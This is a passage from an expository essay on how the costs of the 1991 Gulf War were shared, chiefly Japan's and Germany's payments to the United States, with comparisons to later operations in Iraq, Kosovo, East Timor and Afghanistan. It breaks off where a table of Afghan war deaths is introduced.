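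The bill also lacked the votes to pass. Kaifu's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had lost control of the upper house in 1989 and needed help from the opposition. In late October, an Asahi Shimbun survey of lower house members found that only 63.5 percent of those in the LDP, and none in the opposition, supported the bill. Among the public, 58 percent opposed it. In another poll, the cabinet's approval fell from over 50 percent to 33 percent. The party withdrew the bill in November.

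It is debatable how much the constitution itself kept Japan from sending troops. Ichiro Ozawa, the LDP's secretary general, argued that it already allowed Japan to send them in support of UN decisions, and some senior Foreign Ministry officials also favoured doing so. The government might well have adopted Ozawa's reading if its bill had been more popular and it had held a majority in both houses. But Kaifu did not want to send military units, and the polls gave him little reason to change his mind.

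### Another $9 billion

On 14 January 1991, the day before the UN deadline, Bush met the Japanese foreign minister, Taro Nakayama, and urged Japan to give "the maximum cooperation possible". Nakayama made no new financial commitment, according to the Los Angeles Times. A week later, with the war under way, Brady asked Finance Minister Ryutaro Hashimoto for $9 billion, and Hashimoto agreed almost at once.

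Former Japanese officials have said that the Americans had no basis for the figure, but that Japan had "no other choice" than to pay. The figure had at least some arithmetic behind it. American officials expected the war to cost $500 million a day, or $45 billion for the first three months of the year. According to the Los Angeles Times, Japanese media reported that Japan would pay 20 percent, the same share as the United States, and that the Gulf states, Germany and others would pay the other 60 percent. The United States ended up bearing a smaller share of the war's incremental cost than Japan.

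The new pledge came to about 10,000 yen per person in Japan, and in early February only 39 percent of the public approved of it. The government planned to issue short-term bonds and repay them with temporary increases in petroleum, cigarette and corporate taxes, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Japan to Fund Its Gulf Pledge With Tax Increases*. To win votes in the upper house, it dropped the cigarette tax and promised to cut spending, including on Japan's own armed forces, to help pay for the American war. The LDP also agreed to support the candidate of Komeito, a smaller opposition party, in the election for governor of Tokyo. The candidate lost, and Ozawa resigned as the LDP's secretary general.

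Komeito and the other opposition parties also wanted the $9 billion spent only on non-lethal purposes. Kaifu said the money would pay for food, medicine and transport, although his officials admitted they could not guarantee this, according to the Los Angeles Times. The condition annoyed the Americans, but it can't have restricted them much, because they had plenty of food and transport to pay for, and Japanese money spent on these freed American money for ammunition.

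The Diet gave its final approval on 6 March, about a week after the fighting had stopped.

### The dispute over the pledge

Brady and Hashimoto had not settled which countries would get the money, or whether Japan owed dollars or yen. As with South Korea's pledge, there seems to have been no signed agreement.

American officials believed that the whole $9 billion was for the United States, but in early February the Japanese government issued a press release saying that it was for the multinational forces. Japan had probably intended this from the start, since a British minister had already told Parliament on 31 January that the money was "for the multinational forces" (Hansard 1991). Japan had used its first $2 billion for the coalition in the same way, and some $260 million of that had not gone to the United States. But Brady had apparently based his request on American costs, so he had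 some reason to think that all of the money was coming to Washington.

The Diet had approved 1.17 trillion yen, which was worth $9 billion at 130 yen to the dollar. By the Friday after the vote the rate was 136.30, according to the Los Angeles Times. Japan did not plan to hand over the yen until late March, and its officials hoped that the United States would draw the money slowly so as not to disturb the exchange rate, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Even After the Gulf War, Japan Debates Its World Role* reported. GAO's figures show what happened to the pledge, in millions of dollars:

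| | To the United States | To other countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What American officials expected | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| What Japan first paid, after the fall in the yen | 7,832 | 700 | 8,532 |
| Extra payment in July 1991 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Final result | 8,332 | 700 | 9,032 |

The fall in the yen had cut the dollar value of the pledge by $468 million, or about 5 percent. Japan made this up in July with another 70 billion yen, after American criticism, according to MEES's *New Japanese Commitment Takes Total Gulf War Donations to $9bn* (1991). American officials had earlier expected the extra money to go through a UN fund for refugees, and GAO describes it as a contribution to post-combat costs. Describing it as new aid of this kind may have made it easier for Japan to pay without admitting that it had owed the original pledge in dollars.

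On 11 July Bush met Kaifu and accepted Japan's position on how to divide the money. Nakanishi's claim that Japan yielded is fair on the currency, but the United States yielded on the recipients and received $668 million less than it had expected. Japan could say that it had contributed a full $9 billion, although not all of it went to the United States.

The amounts in dispute were small beside the pledge, and a one-page agreement naming a currency and the recipients would have prevented the argument.

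### Germany

Germany refused to pay, then changed its mind within about a week. On 15 September 1990 it pledged $2 billion, according to a US Air Force chronology on GulfLINK (1996), the Pentagon's archive of Gulf War records.

The Gulf crisis coincided with German unification. On 12 September 1990 the two German states signed the treaty in which the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union gave up their remaining rights over Germany. Unification followed on 3 October, but the Soviet Union did not ratify the treaty until March 1991 and still had several hundred thousand troops in the east. Chancellor Helmut Kohl needed American goodwill and had strong reasons to avoid military action. Unification was also expensive. In May 1990 the West German federal and state governments had agreed on a fund of 115 billion marks for the east, to last until the end of 1994, but this turned out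 to be far too little.

Germany's contribution to American costs included about $270 million in cash for transport and $782 million in goods and services. The goods included East German equipment, which Germany had just inherited and could give away cheaply. In February 1991 the Los Angeles Times called this equipment "shoddy", and GAO found that the Pentagon had overvalued the vehicles by about $44 million. But GAO also noted that the accounts left out part of what Germany had spent moving American troops and equipment from their German bases to the ports.

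By late February Germany had paid $2.1 billion of the $5.5 billion it had pledged for 1991, while Japan, still waiting for the Diet's approval, had paid none of its $9 billion.

Germany also pledged about $2.7 billion in military aid to Turkey, Israel and Britain, which brought its military contributions to more than $9 billion, close to Japan's $11 billion. It sent ships to the central and eastern Mediterranean and a squadron of fighter aircraft to Turkey. The government considered the aircraft deployment consistent with the Basic Law because it helped defend Turkey, a NATO ally bordering Iraq. The aircraft did not attack Iraq, but an Iraqi attack on Turkey could have brought German pilots into the war, and Japan had accepted no comparable risk.

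To help pay for this, Germany added a temporary surcharge of 7.5 percent to income and corporation tax from July 1991. The government justified it by citing the Gulf War and the needs of eastern Germany and eastern Europe. Kohl had promised before the election of December 1990 not to raise taxes for unification, and the war gave him a less embarrassing reason to raise them. It is therefore hard to say how much of the surcharge was really for the Gulf.

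### "Chequebook diplomacy"

American politicians began complaining before Japan or Germany had pledged much. Senator Sam Nunn called their first responses "absolutely ridiculous". Representative Patricia Schroeder said the Japanese were "laughing all the way to the bank", according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank.

In the Los Angeles Times in September 1990, Kerry Abelson and Graham Allison calculated that American troops in Saudi Arabia were saving Japan nearly $150 billion on its oil bill. They assumed that Iraq would otherwise have gained control over the world oil price and pushed it up as sharply as in 1979, to about $50 a barrel. That was possible, but it was a guess about what would have happened if nobody had opposed Iraq. Every other oil importer, including the United States, would have saved money too, so the calculation cannot show what Japan's fair share was.

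Later complaints were mostly about speed. By the end of February 1991 the United States had received only $1.3 billion of the $10.7 billion it expected from Japan. Critics also noted that half of the first $4 billion was loans. Tadokoro compares Japan to "a broken cash machine that gave out cash whenever it was beaten". People derided Japan's contribution as "chequebook diplomacy", meaning a rich country was paying to keep its own citizens out of danger.

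The most painful episode for Japan came in March 1991, when Kuwait's government ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times and other major newspapers to thank the coalition for liberating the country. The advertisement listed dozens of states that had helped but left out Japan, according to an editor's note to Nakanishi's essay. Nelidov also mentions the omission and adds that Nakayama was not invited to a postwar meeting in Washington, although his European counterparts were.

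Nakanishi says nobody knows whether Kuwait left Japan out of the advertisement on purpose. Japan had given most of its money to the United States, so Kuwaiti officials may have been less aware of that money than of the armies on their territory. Either way, Japan had been paying to influence the American government's opinion of it, and the advertisement is weak evidence of what that opinion was.

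### Sending people after all

Two weeks after the ceasefire of 28 February, Japan's Foreign Ministry proposed sending minesweepers to the Gulf. James Auer, an American specialist on Japan's defence, had just made the same suggestion in a Japanese newspaper. He wrote that Iraq had reported more than a thousand mines on international shipping routes and that clearing them would take at least six months. His article, described in the chapter *Auer's Proposal*, presented minesweeping as a way for Japan to "break a sweat".

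This time the Japanese government needed no new law to send minesweepers. It relied on Article 99 of the Self-Defense Forces Law, which made clearing mines one of the navy's tasks. A Komeito politician objected that the article applied only to Japanese waters, but the government did not need the Diet's approval. The public supported the mission by 56 percent to 30. Business leaders did too, because Japanese tankers used the route.

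The government also consulted China, South Korea and other Asian countries before approving the mission on 24 April, because it feared reviving memories of Japanese militarism. A senior Chinese official replied that sending the Self-Defense Forces abroad was "an extremely sensitive issue in whatever form", but expressed understanding for Japan's part in reconstruction, according to records described by The Japan Times (2022).

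Bush asked Japan for minesweepers in August 1990, and Japan sent them eight months later. The constitution had not changed, but the end of the fighting had removed both the danger and the main legal objection, which was to helping a force at war.

In June 1992 the Diet passed the International Peace Cooperation Law, which allowed the Self-Defense Forces to join UN peacekeeping operations under strict conditions. By October Japanese soldiers were serving in Cambodia. The law still did not allow Japan to fight in a coalition like that of 1991, but it created a legal basis for sending personnel abroad, which Kaifu had failed to get in 1990.

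Germany changed its position through the courts. In the early 1990s it sent troops to a UN mission in Somalia, ships to the Adriatic to monitor an embargo, and crews for NATO radar aircraft over Bosnia. Opposition politicians challenged these deployments, and on 12 July 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the Basic Law allowed Germany to send armed forces abroad within a system of collective security such as the UN or NATO. The court also required the government to get approval from the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, normally before the troops left.

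The judges were interpreting the same articles that had been in force in 1990, so the constitution had been less restrictive than the government had said. Lawyers could still argue about whether the ruling would have allowed Germany to fight Iraq, because the Gulf coalition had the Security Council's permission but neither the UN nor NATO commanded it. But if the government had wanted to take part, it could have tested the question in court instead of treating it as settled.

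### Did paying earn any credit?

Many Japanese politicians and officials concluded from the war that money earned no gratitude, but the public record does not entirely support them. On 14 September 1990, Bush thanked Japan for its "significant contribution" (The American Presidency Project, 1990). General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition, also expressed deep gratitude for the money. Bush and Kaifu settled their dispute in July 1991 at Bush's summer house in Maine, where Bush accepted an invitation to visit Japan, according to the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library.

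Such politeness is weak evidence, since presidents usually thank countries that contribute billions of dollars. The likely consequences of a Japanese refusal matter more. Japan's relations with the United States were already poor. In 1987, Americans learned that a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba had illegally sold machine tools to the Soviet Union, and the backlash in Congress disrupted a joint project to build a fighter aircraft. Refusing to help in the Gulf would have given Congress a much stronger grievance, when the end of the Cold War was already making some people ask what the alliance was for.

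Japanese officials seem to have understood this. *Burden-sharing in the Persian Gulf War* (1994) found that Japan's contribution fitted the theory that states pay because they depend on an ally, and did not fit theories based on the threat from Iraq or on free riding. If Japan was paying to protect its alliance with the United States, it got the result it wanted. American forces stayed in Japan, and in 1997 the two governments agreed on new guidelines for defence co-operation. The payments did little to bring about the guidelines, which were a response to the danger of war in Korea. But the alliance they built on might have been weaker if Japan had paid nothing.

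Much the same is true of Germany, which completed its unification with American support and remained under NATO's protection. It also seems to have got more credit than Japan for a smaller contribution. In March 1991 a Los Angeles Times editorial criticised Japan for substituting money for people and said that Germany, under similar constraints, had "somehow managed to establish more of a presence". Germany had sent one squadron to Turkey and some ships to the Mediterranean, which cost it far less than its cash contribution.

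The way Japan paid probably also hurt its reputation. Its first $1 billion, the next $3 billion and the final $9 billion each followed American complaints or requests, and most of the cash arrived after the war. Americans could reasonably conclude that Japan had paid because it was pressured. Japan would probably have received more thanks for the same first $4 billion if it had offered the money in August 1990, before anyone asked.

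## Who fought in 1991, and who was paid to take part?

The table compares the forces that the main participants sent to the Gulf with what each paid towards the extra American cost of the war. The allied troop numbers come from the Institute of Medicine's *Gulf War Veterans* (1999), the allied combat aircraft numbers from Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the American force figures from the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). The allied payments are the cash and goods delivered by April 1992. The American payment is the rest of the $61.1 billion cost, before counting interest on the foreign cash.

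| Country | Troops in the Gulf | Combat aircraft | Paid towards American costs ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 541,400 | 1,624 (including tankers and transports) | about 7 |
| Saudi Arabia | 100,000 | 278 | 16.8 |
| Britain | 45,400 | 79 | none |
| Egypt | 33,600 | 32 | none |
| France | 14,600 | 41 | none |
| Syria | 14,500 | none listed | none |
| Kuwait | 9,900 | 40 | 16.1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 4,300 | 53 | 4.1 |
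| South Korea | 200 | none | 0.3 |
| Japan | none | none | 10.0 |
| Germany | none | none | 6.5 |

Britain, Egypt, France and Syria sent 108,000 troops between them and paid the United States nothing, while Japan and Germany paid $16.5 billion and did not fight. Saudi Arabia was both the largest payer and the largest supplier of troops after the United States, so the coalition did not divide neatly into states that paid and states that fought.

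The Saudi troop figure is uncertain. Weitsman (2010), in *Wartime Alliances versus Coalition Warfare*, puts it at around 50,000, half the number in the table. But her coalition total of nearly 800,000 matches the sum of the Institute of Medicine's national figures and the American strength if the Saudis had 100,000. The lower figure may leave out soldiers who stayed at their usual bases, since Saudi Arabia was the only large contributor that did not have to send its army abroad. Counts of smaller contingents are also uncertain. For example, one list gives 300 Afghan guerrillas in the coalition and another gives 2,000.

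Many countries sent people for jobs other than fighting. By 1 February 1991, two weeks into the war, 32 countries had joined the United States, but only 13 countries and the Afghans had committed combat forces, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Allied Participation*. Others sent doctors, transport aircraft or specialists in chemical defence, and Niger sent 480 guards for Mecca.

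### What each force did

Saudi Arabia's most valuable contribution was probably its territory. The U.S. Air Force survey describes the Arab allies' bases and forces as the foundation for the whole build-up. American strength in the region rose from 30,000 in mid-August 1990 to 454,000 just before the air war, and most of those people needed somewhere to land, sleep and store ammunition. Saudi Arabia also ran one of the coalition's two parallel chains of command. The United States ran the other, and a joint centre passed information between them and settled disputes. Troops from Arab and Islamic countries could therefore serve without taking orders from an American general.

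Egypt and Syria had their own reasons to oppose Iraq. Kuwaiti refugees had gathered in Cairo, and Egypt was already in dispute with Iraq over Egyptians working there. Syria felt threatened by the invasion and deployed troops in October 1990. Egyptian and Syrian divisions joined the defence of Saudi Arabia, and Egypt had a place on the team that planned the offensive.

Britain put its air and ground forces under American operational control while keeping national command. Its air force was second only to the American one in variety and scale. It also brought equipment the other air forces lacked, including Tornado bombers armed with a weapon for wrecking runways.

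France kept more distance. Its ground troops came under Saudi operational control, and its government decided to commit forces to the offensive only just before it began. After that decision, French air units joined fully in the planning, and French tankers refuelled other countries' aircraft as well as French ones.

Having aircraft in the region did not always mean using them. By 7 February, three weeks into the air war, the Los Angeles Times listed nine countries that had taken part in it: the United States, Britain, Saudi Arabia, France, Italy, Canada, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar. Egypt, Oman and the Emirates were missing, although they owned a fifth of the allied combat aircraft. (The Emirates did fly later.)

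### What only the United States could do

The United States supplied about two thirds of the troops and flew an even larger share of the sorties. The Air Force survey's totals for the American services add up to about 99,000 sorties, and the U.S. Department of War puts the coalition's total at more than 116,000. If the two counts are comparable, the other coalition members flew about 15 percent. GulfLINK's *Statistics of Carrier Fixed-wing Flight Operations During Desert Storm* lists 18,117 sorties from the six American aircraft carriers, which is probably more than those members flew combined.

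The allies could not do some of this flying at all. The survey's tables show only American services using stealth bombers, heavy B-52 bombers and ship-launched cruise missiles. For other tasks, the allies had the right equipment but too little of it. Britain, France and Saudi Arabia all had tankers, for example, but the US Air Force flew 11,024 refuelling sorties, almost a sixth of its total. It flew another 16,600 sorties to move people and cargo.

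The United States differed most from the other coalition members in its ability to move an army. In the last week of the war, the US Marine Corps alone had 92,500 people in the region, nearly as many as the British, Egyptian and French contingents combined. No other coalition member could have brought half a million people to the Gulf in under seven months, however much money it had.

### Who died

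The U.S. Department of Defense's *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992) names more than 360 Americans whose deaths it attributes directly to the operation. The list covers deaths from 3 August 1990 to 15 December 1991 and includes several civilian contractors. It does not give causes of death, but it starts more than five months before the fighting and ends more than nine months after, so it must include many people who died in accidents or from illness.

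Coalition troops were also in danger from their own side. According to Weitsman, American forces killed as many British soldiers as the Iraqis did, and friendly fire caused nearly a quarter of American casualties. The safety of a country's troops therefore depended on how well its partners communicated and navigated, as well as on how weak the enemy was.

Senegal suffered one of the worst losses in proportion to the number of troops it sent. A transport aircraft crash killed 92 of its about 500 soldiers, nearly a fifth of the contingent, along with six Saudi crew. By comparison, fewer than one in a thousand of the American troops deployed died from all causes.

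None of this appears in the accounts of who paid what. A table of cash contributions gives Senegal a zero.

### What the participants received

The clearest payment to a participant came from the United States, which forgave Egypt's $7 billion debt. GAO counted this among the related costs of the operation. It comes to about $208,000 for each of the 33,600 Egyptian troops.

The $7 billion in cancelled debt can't be read as a price per soldier. Egypt had been falling behind on its debts to Germany, and if its American debts were in a similar state, cancelling them cost Washington much less than that. Egypt had also lost trade through the embargo and had its own reasons to oppose Iraq. The debt relief may have determined how many troops Egypt sent, or how long they stayed, without being the reason it sent any. It was certainly a reward, and other governments considering whether to help could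 see it.

Syria received money from the Gulf states. By May 1991, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates had pledged $3.6 billion to a group of countries that included Syria, Morocco, Pakistan and Bangladesh, all four of which had sent troops. The group also included Somalia and Djibouti, which are not listed among the countries that sent troops, so the money was not simply pay for soldiers. GAO did not say how much of the $3.6 billion was for Syria.

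One possible test is whether donors paid the troop-senders faster than they paid countries that were only being compensated. At first sight they did:

| Gulf states' aid by May 1991 ($ million) | Pledged | Paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Egypt, Turkey and Jordan | 6,168 | 3,863 | 63% |
| To the group including Syria | 3,636 | 2,845 | 78% |

But most of the gap is due to Kuwait, which had paid only $855 million of the $2.5 billion it owed to Egypt, Turkey and Jordan. Without Kuwait, the shares are 82 and 85 percent, which is hardly a difference at all. (The test was never a clean one, because Egypt had sent more troops than anyone in the second group.)

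Turkey received a share of the aid for front-line states and of Germany's military assistance. Belgium and Germany also sent it fighter squadrons, and Italy sent reconnaissance aircraft at Turkey's request. These aircraft may have mattered more than a loan to a country on Iraq's border, because an Iraqi attack would then have involved several NATO members at once.

Britain also received help with its costs. It shared the $2.7 billion of German military aid with Turkey and Israel, and South Korea gave it $30 million. GAO did not name France as a recipient of the German aid. Japan gave $700 million of its 1991 contribution to countries other than the United States. These sums are much harder to trace than the $54 billion, because the American auditors were tracking money paid to the United States.

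Israel was an unusual recipient because the coalition wanted it to stay out of the war. Iraq fired missiles at Israel, hoping to split the coalition, but Israel did not retaliate. Its restraint arguably helped the Americans more than another armoured division would have. GAO did not say that the German aid was a reward for this restraint.

### Could money stand in for lives?

Americans who complained about "chequebook diplomacy" were criticizing Japan and Germany, but they were also implying that Washington was in effect hiring out its soldiers.

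The United States does not fit the description of a hired army well. Bush had sent troops to Saudi Arabia before he asked anyone for money, and the United States made no profit, since the war cost it a few billion dollars more than it received. American taxpayers also kept paying the regular soldiers' ordinary wages, so the nearest thing to hiring was the foreign money for danger pay and reservists.

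The accusation is harder to dismiss if we consider only the danger. Japan and Germany helped pay for a war in which other countries' citizens died. Repaying an army for its fuel does not make up for those deaths, and by 1992 none of the foreign money had gone to benefits for veterans or their survivors.

Money can reduce danger, though. The coalition bombed Iraqi forces for six weeks before its ground troops advanced, and dropped 88,500 tons of bombs. This was expensive, and a government worried about the bill might have sent in the army sooner. Japan's money may well have saved some American lives in this way, but nobody could say how many. Most of it arrived after the fighting had ended, but it could still influence decisions in January because Washington could expect it.

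A more practical reply to the critics is that more foreign troops would have made the war harder to run. Weitsman gives this some support, arguing that large coalitions can fight less well because they complicate decisions, mix incompatible equipment and bring together troops with different rules about when to shoot. In the Gulf, the coalition's joint centre began with too few experienced staff, no shared procedures and poor communications, and its working relationships kept changing as more countries arrived. The commanders did not always agree on tactics. The United States put a great deal of effort into keeping the coalition together, including training courses on Saudi customs.

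This is a good argument against adding another twenty small contingents, but a much weaker one against adding a German division. German officers had spent decades preparing to fight beside Americans in NATO, so their troops would surely have been easier to absorb than the Syrians, who had no such history with the Americans. The coalition absorbed about 260,000 foreign troops under two separate commands, and Weitsman herself judges it extremely effective. The argument also depends on German or Japanese troops being an addition to the force. They could instead have replaced some of the 300,000 Americans who arrived after early November, which would have spread the danger more widely without enlarging the force.

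Japan was a different case because there were doubts about what its forces would be allowed to do. In January 1991, its $9 billion was probably more useful to the Americans than anything it could have sent to the front. This suggests that the critics were asking for something that would have helped them less, though it does not make the exchange fair.

### What the payers got to decide

The payers had very little say over how the war was fought, unless they also had troops or territory to offer. Weitsman describes a planning team for the offensive with representatives from the United States, Britain, Egypt and France. Britain, Egypt and France had paid the United States nothing. Japan, Germany, Kuwait and the Emirates, which together had paid almost $37 billion, were not on the team. Being on it did not guarantee much influence either, because the Americans did much of the work themselves,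 with one British officer in the planning cell.

Saudi Arabia did have influence. Within two weeks of the invasion it had set up a joint planning directorate with the United States, and the American headquarters moved into the same building as the Saudi defence ministry. Saudi officers had operational control of French ground troops. American soldiers lived under a ban on alcohol and a civilian dress code, and their radio and television service was monitored for anything that might offend. This influence seems to have come more from Saudi Arabia's bases than from the $16.8 billion it paid. Kuwait paid nearly as much and got nothing similar, and the Americans would have needed Saudi bases even if the Saudis had paid nothing.

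Japan and Germany set conditions only on what their money could buy, and GAO found that the other donors set none. Nothing in these accounts suggests that any donor tied its money to a war aim.

The countries that paid may not have needed to influence the countries that fought, because they all wanted Iraq out of Kuwait. We can only see a payer's influence when the payer and the fighter want different things.

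Any disagreement was most likely over the decision to stop after 100 hours of ground fighting, because by then Kuwait was free and the coalition could have gone further into Iraq. Japan had not yet paid any of its $9 billion, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait still owed large sums months later, so any of them could have threatened to withhold the money if they disliked how the war was going. But such a threat would have been risky for governments that depended on American protection, and it would have worked better for ending a war than for prolonging one.

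The troop contributors could apply pressure more simply, by staying where they were. Weitsman notes that the partners had agreed easily to defend Saudi Arabia and, with slightly more difficulty, to expel Iraq from Kuwait. Carrying on into Iraq would have meant asking them to agree to something new in the middle of a battle, without the clear permission that Resolution 678 gave for freeing Kuwait.

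Money did give Washington one reason of its own to stop. The 1991 pledges were mostly fixed sums and did not quite cover the cost of the war as fought, so the United States would have had to pay for every extra day of fighting itself unless the donors agreed to a third round of pledges.

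## How were costs divided in the operations between 1991 and 2011?

No operation after the 1991 Gulf War raised foreign cash on the same scale. Over the next twenty years, the United States and its allies policed Iraq, bombed Yugoslavia, fought in Afghanistan and invaded Iraq, while Australia led a force into East Timor. States mostly paid for the forces they sent, and when they couldn't, a richer partner sometimes paid.

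### Iraq after 1991

The ceasefire terms left Iraq under an embargo and required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under UN inspection. American, British and French aircraft also patrolled no-fly zones over northern and southern Iraq. France left the northern patrols in 1996 and the southern ones in 1998, while the United States and Britain continued until 2003. They paid for their own flights, but Saudi Arabia and Kuwait gave them bases, fuel and services in the south.

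Iraq never shot down a crewed aircraft on these patrols, and the worst losses had other causes. In April 1994 American fighter pilots mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. In June 1996 a truck bomb at Khobar Towers, a housing complex in Saudi Arabia, killed 19 American airmen.

The UN Security Council wanted Iraq to pay for the inspectors. In 1991 it offered to let Iraq sell some oil if the proceeds went into a UN-controlled escrow account, but Iraq refused. The Deseret News article *U.N. panel with important task of watching Iraq is nearly broke* (1993) cited unnamed sources who thought the inspectors had spent nearly $80 million by the end of 1993. Iraq had contributed nothing, and Saudi Arabia had quietly put in at least $30 million.

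In October 1992 the UN Security Council decided to take Iraqi money held abroad. Its *Resolution 778 (1992)* set out what the escrow account would pay for, including the full cost of the inspections and half the cost of marking the border with Kuwait. The United Nations' *Iraqi oil revenues to be transferred to pay for consequences of Kuwait* estimated Iraq's frozen assets at between $500 million and $1 billion.

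By June 1994 the account had received $255.7 million, according to a list in Hansard (1995). The United States had paid in $124 million, Saudi Arabia $70.6 million and Kuwait $22 million. All of these payments appear in the list as donations, but part of the American money probably belonged to Iraq, since American banks held some of its frozen funds.

Iraq paid far more for the damage it had done. In 1991 the Security Council held it liable for losses that resulted directly from the invasion of Kuwait, and created the UN Compensation Commission to judge claims and pay them from Iraqi oil revenue. Claimants asked for $352 billion in about 2.7 million claims, and the commission awarded $52.4 billion, or 15 percent (Gaffey 2022, *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council*). It gave priority to individuals. Someone forced to leave Kuwait or Iraq could get a fixed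 $2,500, and a family $5,000, without a detailed review. Individuals made up nearly all of the 1.5 million successful claimants, but companies, governments and international organisations received more than three quarters of the money.

Collecting it depended on control of Iraq's exports. From 1996 Iraq sold oil under the UN's oil-for-food programme, and according to Blanchard (2006), in *Iraq*, all its legal revenue from these sales went into an escrow account under UN control. The commission therefore didn't have to rely on Iraq to pay. The commission's share of the revenue started at 30 percent, then fell to 25 percent in 2000 and 5 percent in 2003, after the American invasion. The commission suspended the payments at the end of 2014, with Kuwait's support, because Iraq was fighting Islamic State. They resumed in 2018 at 0.5 percent, rose to 3 percent, and ended in January 2022.

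Kuwait's national oil company, which had won $14.7 billion for lost production and sales, was the last claimant to be paid, according to AP's *UN panel pays $600M to Kuwait oil firm for invasion by Iraq* (2021). The UN commission had decided in 2005 not to pay interest, so the awards lost a good part of their value during the long wait.

None of this money paid for the war, because the UN Compensation Commission's decision *Military Costs* (1994) excluded the costs of the coalition's forces. The table compares what each country had spent on American war costs with the awards to that country, its citizens and its companies, in billions of dollars.

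| Country | Paid towards American war costs | Awarded from Iraqi oil revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 16.1 | 41.2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 16.8 | 1.5 |
| Japan | 10.0 | 0.06 |
| United States | about 7 | 0.7 |
| Germany | 6.5 | 0.08 |
| Egypt | none | 1.9 |

Kuwait received almost four fifths of the awards because it had suffered most of the damage. Japan and Germany got almost nothing back. About nine tenths of Egypt's award went to individuals, many of them presumably workers who had fled Kuwait and Iraq.

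If the commission had accepted military claims, the American costs of $61.1 billion alone would have more than doubled the bill. The Pentagon and refugees would then have had claims on the same oil revenue, which took 31 years to cover the damage.

Few targets of an enforcement operation would be as easy to charge as Iraq, which had lost a war, accepted liability, and depended on a single export that the Security Council could control. Even so, the Council waited more than five years for the first oil money.

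### Kosovo, 1999

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to make it stop attacking the Albanian population of Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. The campaign lasted 78 days, and the UN Security Council did not authorise it.

Thirteen of NATO's 19 members sent aircraft to the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. Weitsman counts about 38,000 sorties, including transport flights. The United States flew over 29,000 of them, or 76 percent. France flew about 2,400, Britain 1,950, the Netherlands 1,250 and Italy 1,080. Germany, which had sent money instead of combat forces to the 1991 Gulf War, flew 636. Weitsman also gives a lower American share of about 60 percent, which may leave out the transport flights.

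The Europeans lagged further behind the Americans in equipment than in sorties. Only a handful of European allies had laser-guided bombs, and barely a tenth of European aircraft could bomb precisely. Britain was the only European state to fire cruise missiles, and France was the only one to contribute significantly to high-altitude bombing at night. The Europeans were also short of reconnaissance aircraft. They could therefore have sent many more aircraft without replacing much of what the Americans were doing.

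In Kosovo in 1999, as in Libya twelve years later, NATO let costs lie where they fell, meaning that each state paid for the forces it sent. Nobody had to negotiate a division of the bill, and the United States, which had the most useful aircraft, paid the most. Its incremental cost was $3.1 billion. NATO's common budgets could not have covered that, since they came to only $1.1 billion in 2000, a quarter of it paid by the United States. But the American cost was only about a twentieth of what the Gulf War had cost, so Washington had much less reason to send senior officials abroad to ask for contributions.

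The Europeans did more once the bombing stopped. They provided between 56 and 70 percent of the peacekeeping troops. Of almost $15 billion in aid to the Balkans between 1993 and 1999, the European Commission and European allies gave about $10.2 billion and the United States $1.2 billion. These aid figures cover the whole region, including Bosnia, and most of those years came before the air campaign, so they can't show that Europe paid to rebuild Kosovo in return for the Americans doing the bombing.

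The danger to the pilots turned out to be small. Yugoslavia shot down two American aircraft, and rescuers recovered both pilots. The United States in particular was unwilling to commit ground forces, which would have been in much more danger.

NATO members may each pay their own costs, but decisions need every member's consent. When the 1999 Kosovo campaign began, the allies had approved only 51 targets. The number reached 976 by June, and every addition needed approval from NATO and national authorities. In the first 40 days, aircraft kept bombing some minor targets they had already destroyed because there were no new ones to attack. The United States kept some of its stealth bomber and cruise missile missions out of NATO's planning, partly for fear of leaks. Even a NATO member that sent no forces could help to delay approval of a target, whereas Japan had no say in choosing targets in the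 1991 Gulf War, despite paying $10 billion.

### East Timor, 1999

In August 1999 the people of East Timor voted for independence from Indonesia, which had invaded the territory in 1975. Militias backed by the Indonesian army responded by killing over a thousand people and burning many towns. Under heavy foreign pressure, Indonesia agreed to admit an international force, and on 15 September the Security Council authorised it to use all necessary measures. Australia led the force and supplied about half of its roughly 11,000 troops.

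The Council left the participating states to pay their own expenses, much as NATO does, but asked the secretary-general to set up a trust fund for states that needed help. Japan gave $100 million, nearly all of the fund's money, and intended it for developing countries. Thailand sent the second-largest contingent and provided the deputy commander, and the Philippines sent troops. Their presence was politically useful because a force of only Australians and Europeans would have looked to many Indonesians like a Western occupation.

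In 1999 Japan again paid for other countries' soldiers, because its law still barred its own from joining a force that might have to fight. This time there was little criticism of "chequebook diplomacy". Japan gave a hundredth of what it had given the United States in 1991, and offered it within weeks of the force's arrival. The money helped poorer countries take part, whereas in 1991 it had reimbursed a rich country that was already sending its army.

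Australia paid for its own troops. The government planned a one-year levy on higher incomes to cover the cost, then dropped it in 2000 when the budget turned out better than expected.

In February 2000 a UN mission took over, and much of the cost passed to UN members collectively. The UN pays for contingents' transport to a mission and reimburses their governments at a flat rate for each soldier. Even so, Henke records that Australia financed the entire deployments of Fiji and the Philippines to the mission. Australia cared more than anyone else about order in the territory, some 600 kilometres from its coast, so it had good reason to pay for partners.

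### Afghanistan

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew Afghanistan's Taliban government, and an international force moved into Kabul. NATO took command of the force in 2003 and gradually extended it across the country. The force peaked in 2011 at more than 130,000 troops from 47 countries.

In Afghanistan, each state again paid for its own contingent, and it also kept control of its own troops. Many governments imposed caveats, which are national restrictions on what a contingent may do or where it may go. Germany kept its soldiers in the north except in emergencies, and some other contingents were not allowed to fight at night. NATO commanders counted dozens of such rules, and a commander with soldiers to spare in one province often could not move them to another. At a summit in Riga in 2006, the allies agreed to help one another in emergencies wherever they happened,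 but most of the restrictions on ordinary operations remained.

The heaviest fighting was in the south and east, where the Americans, British, Canadians and Danes were. Germany and Italy had most of their troops in the north and west. The table gives approximate military deaths from all causes for the whole war and compares them with each country's population in 2010.

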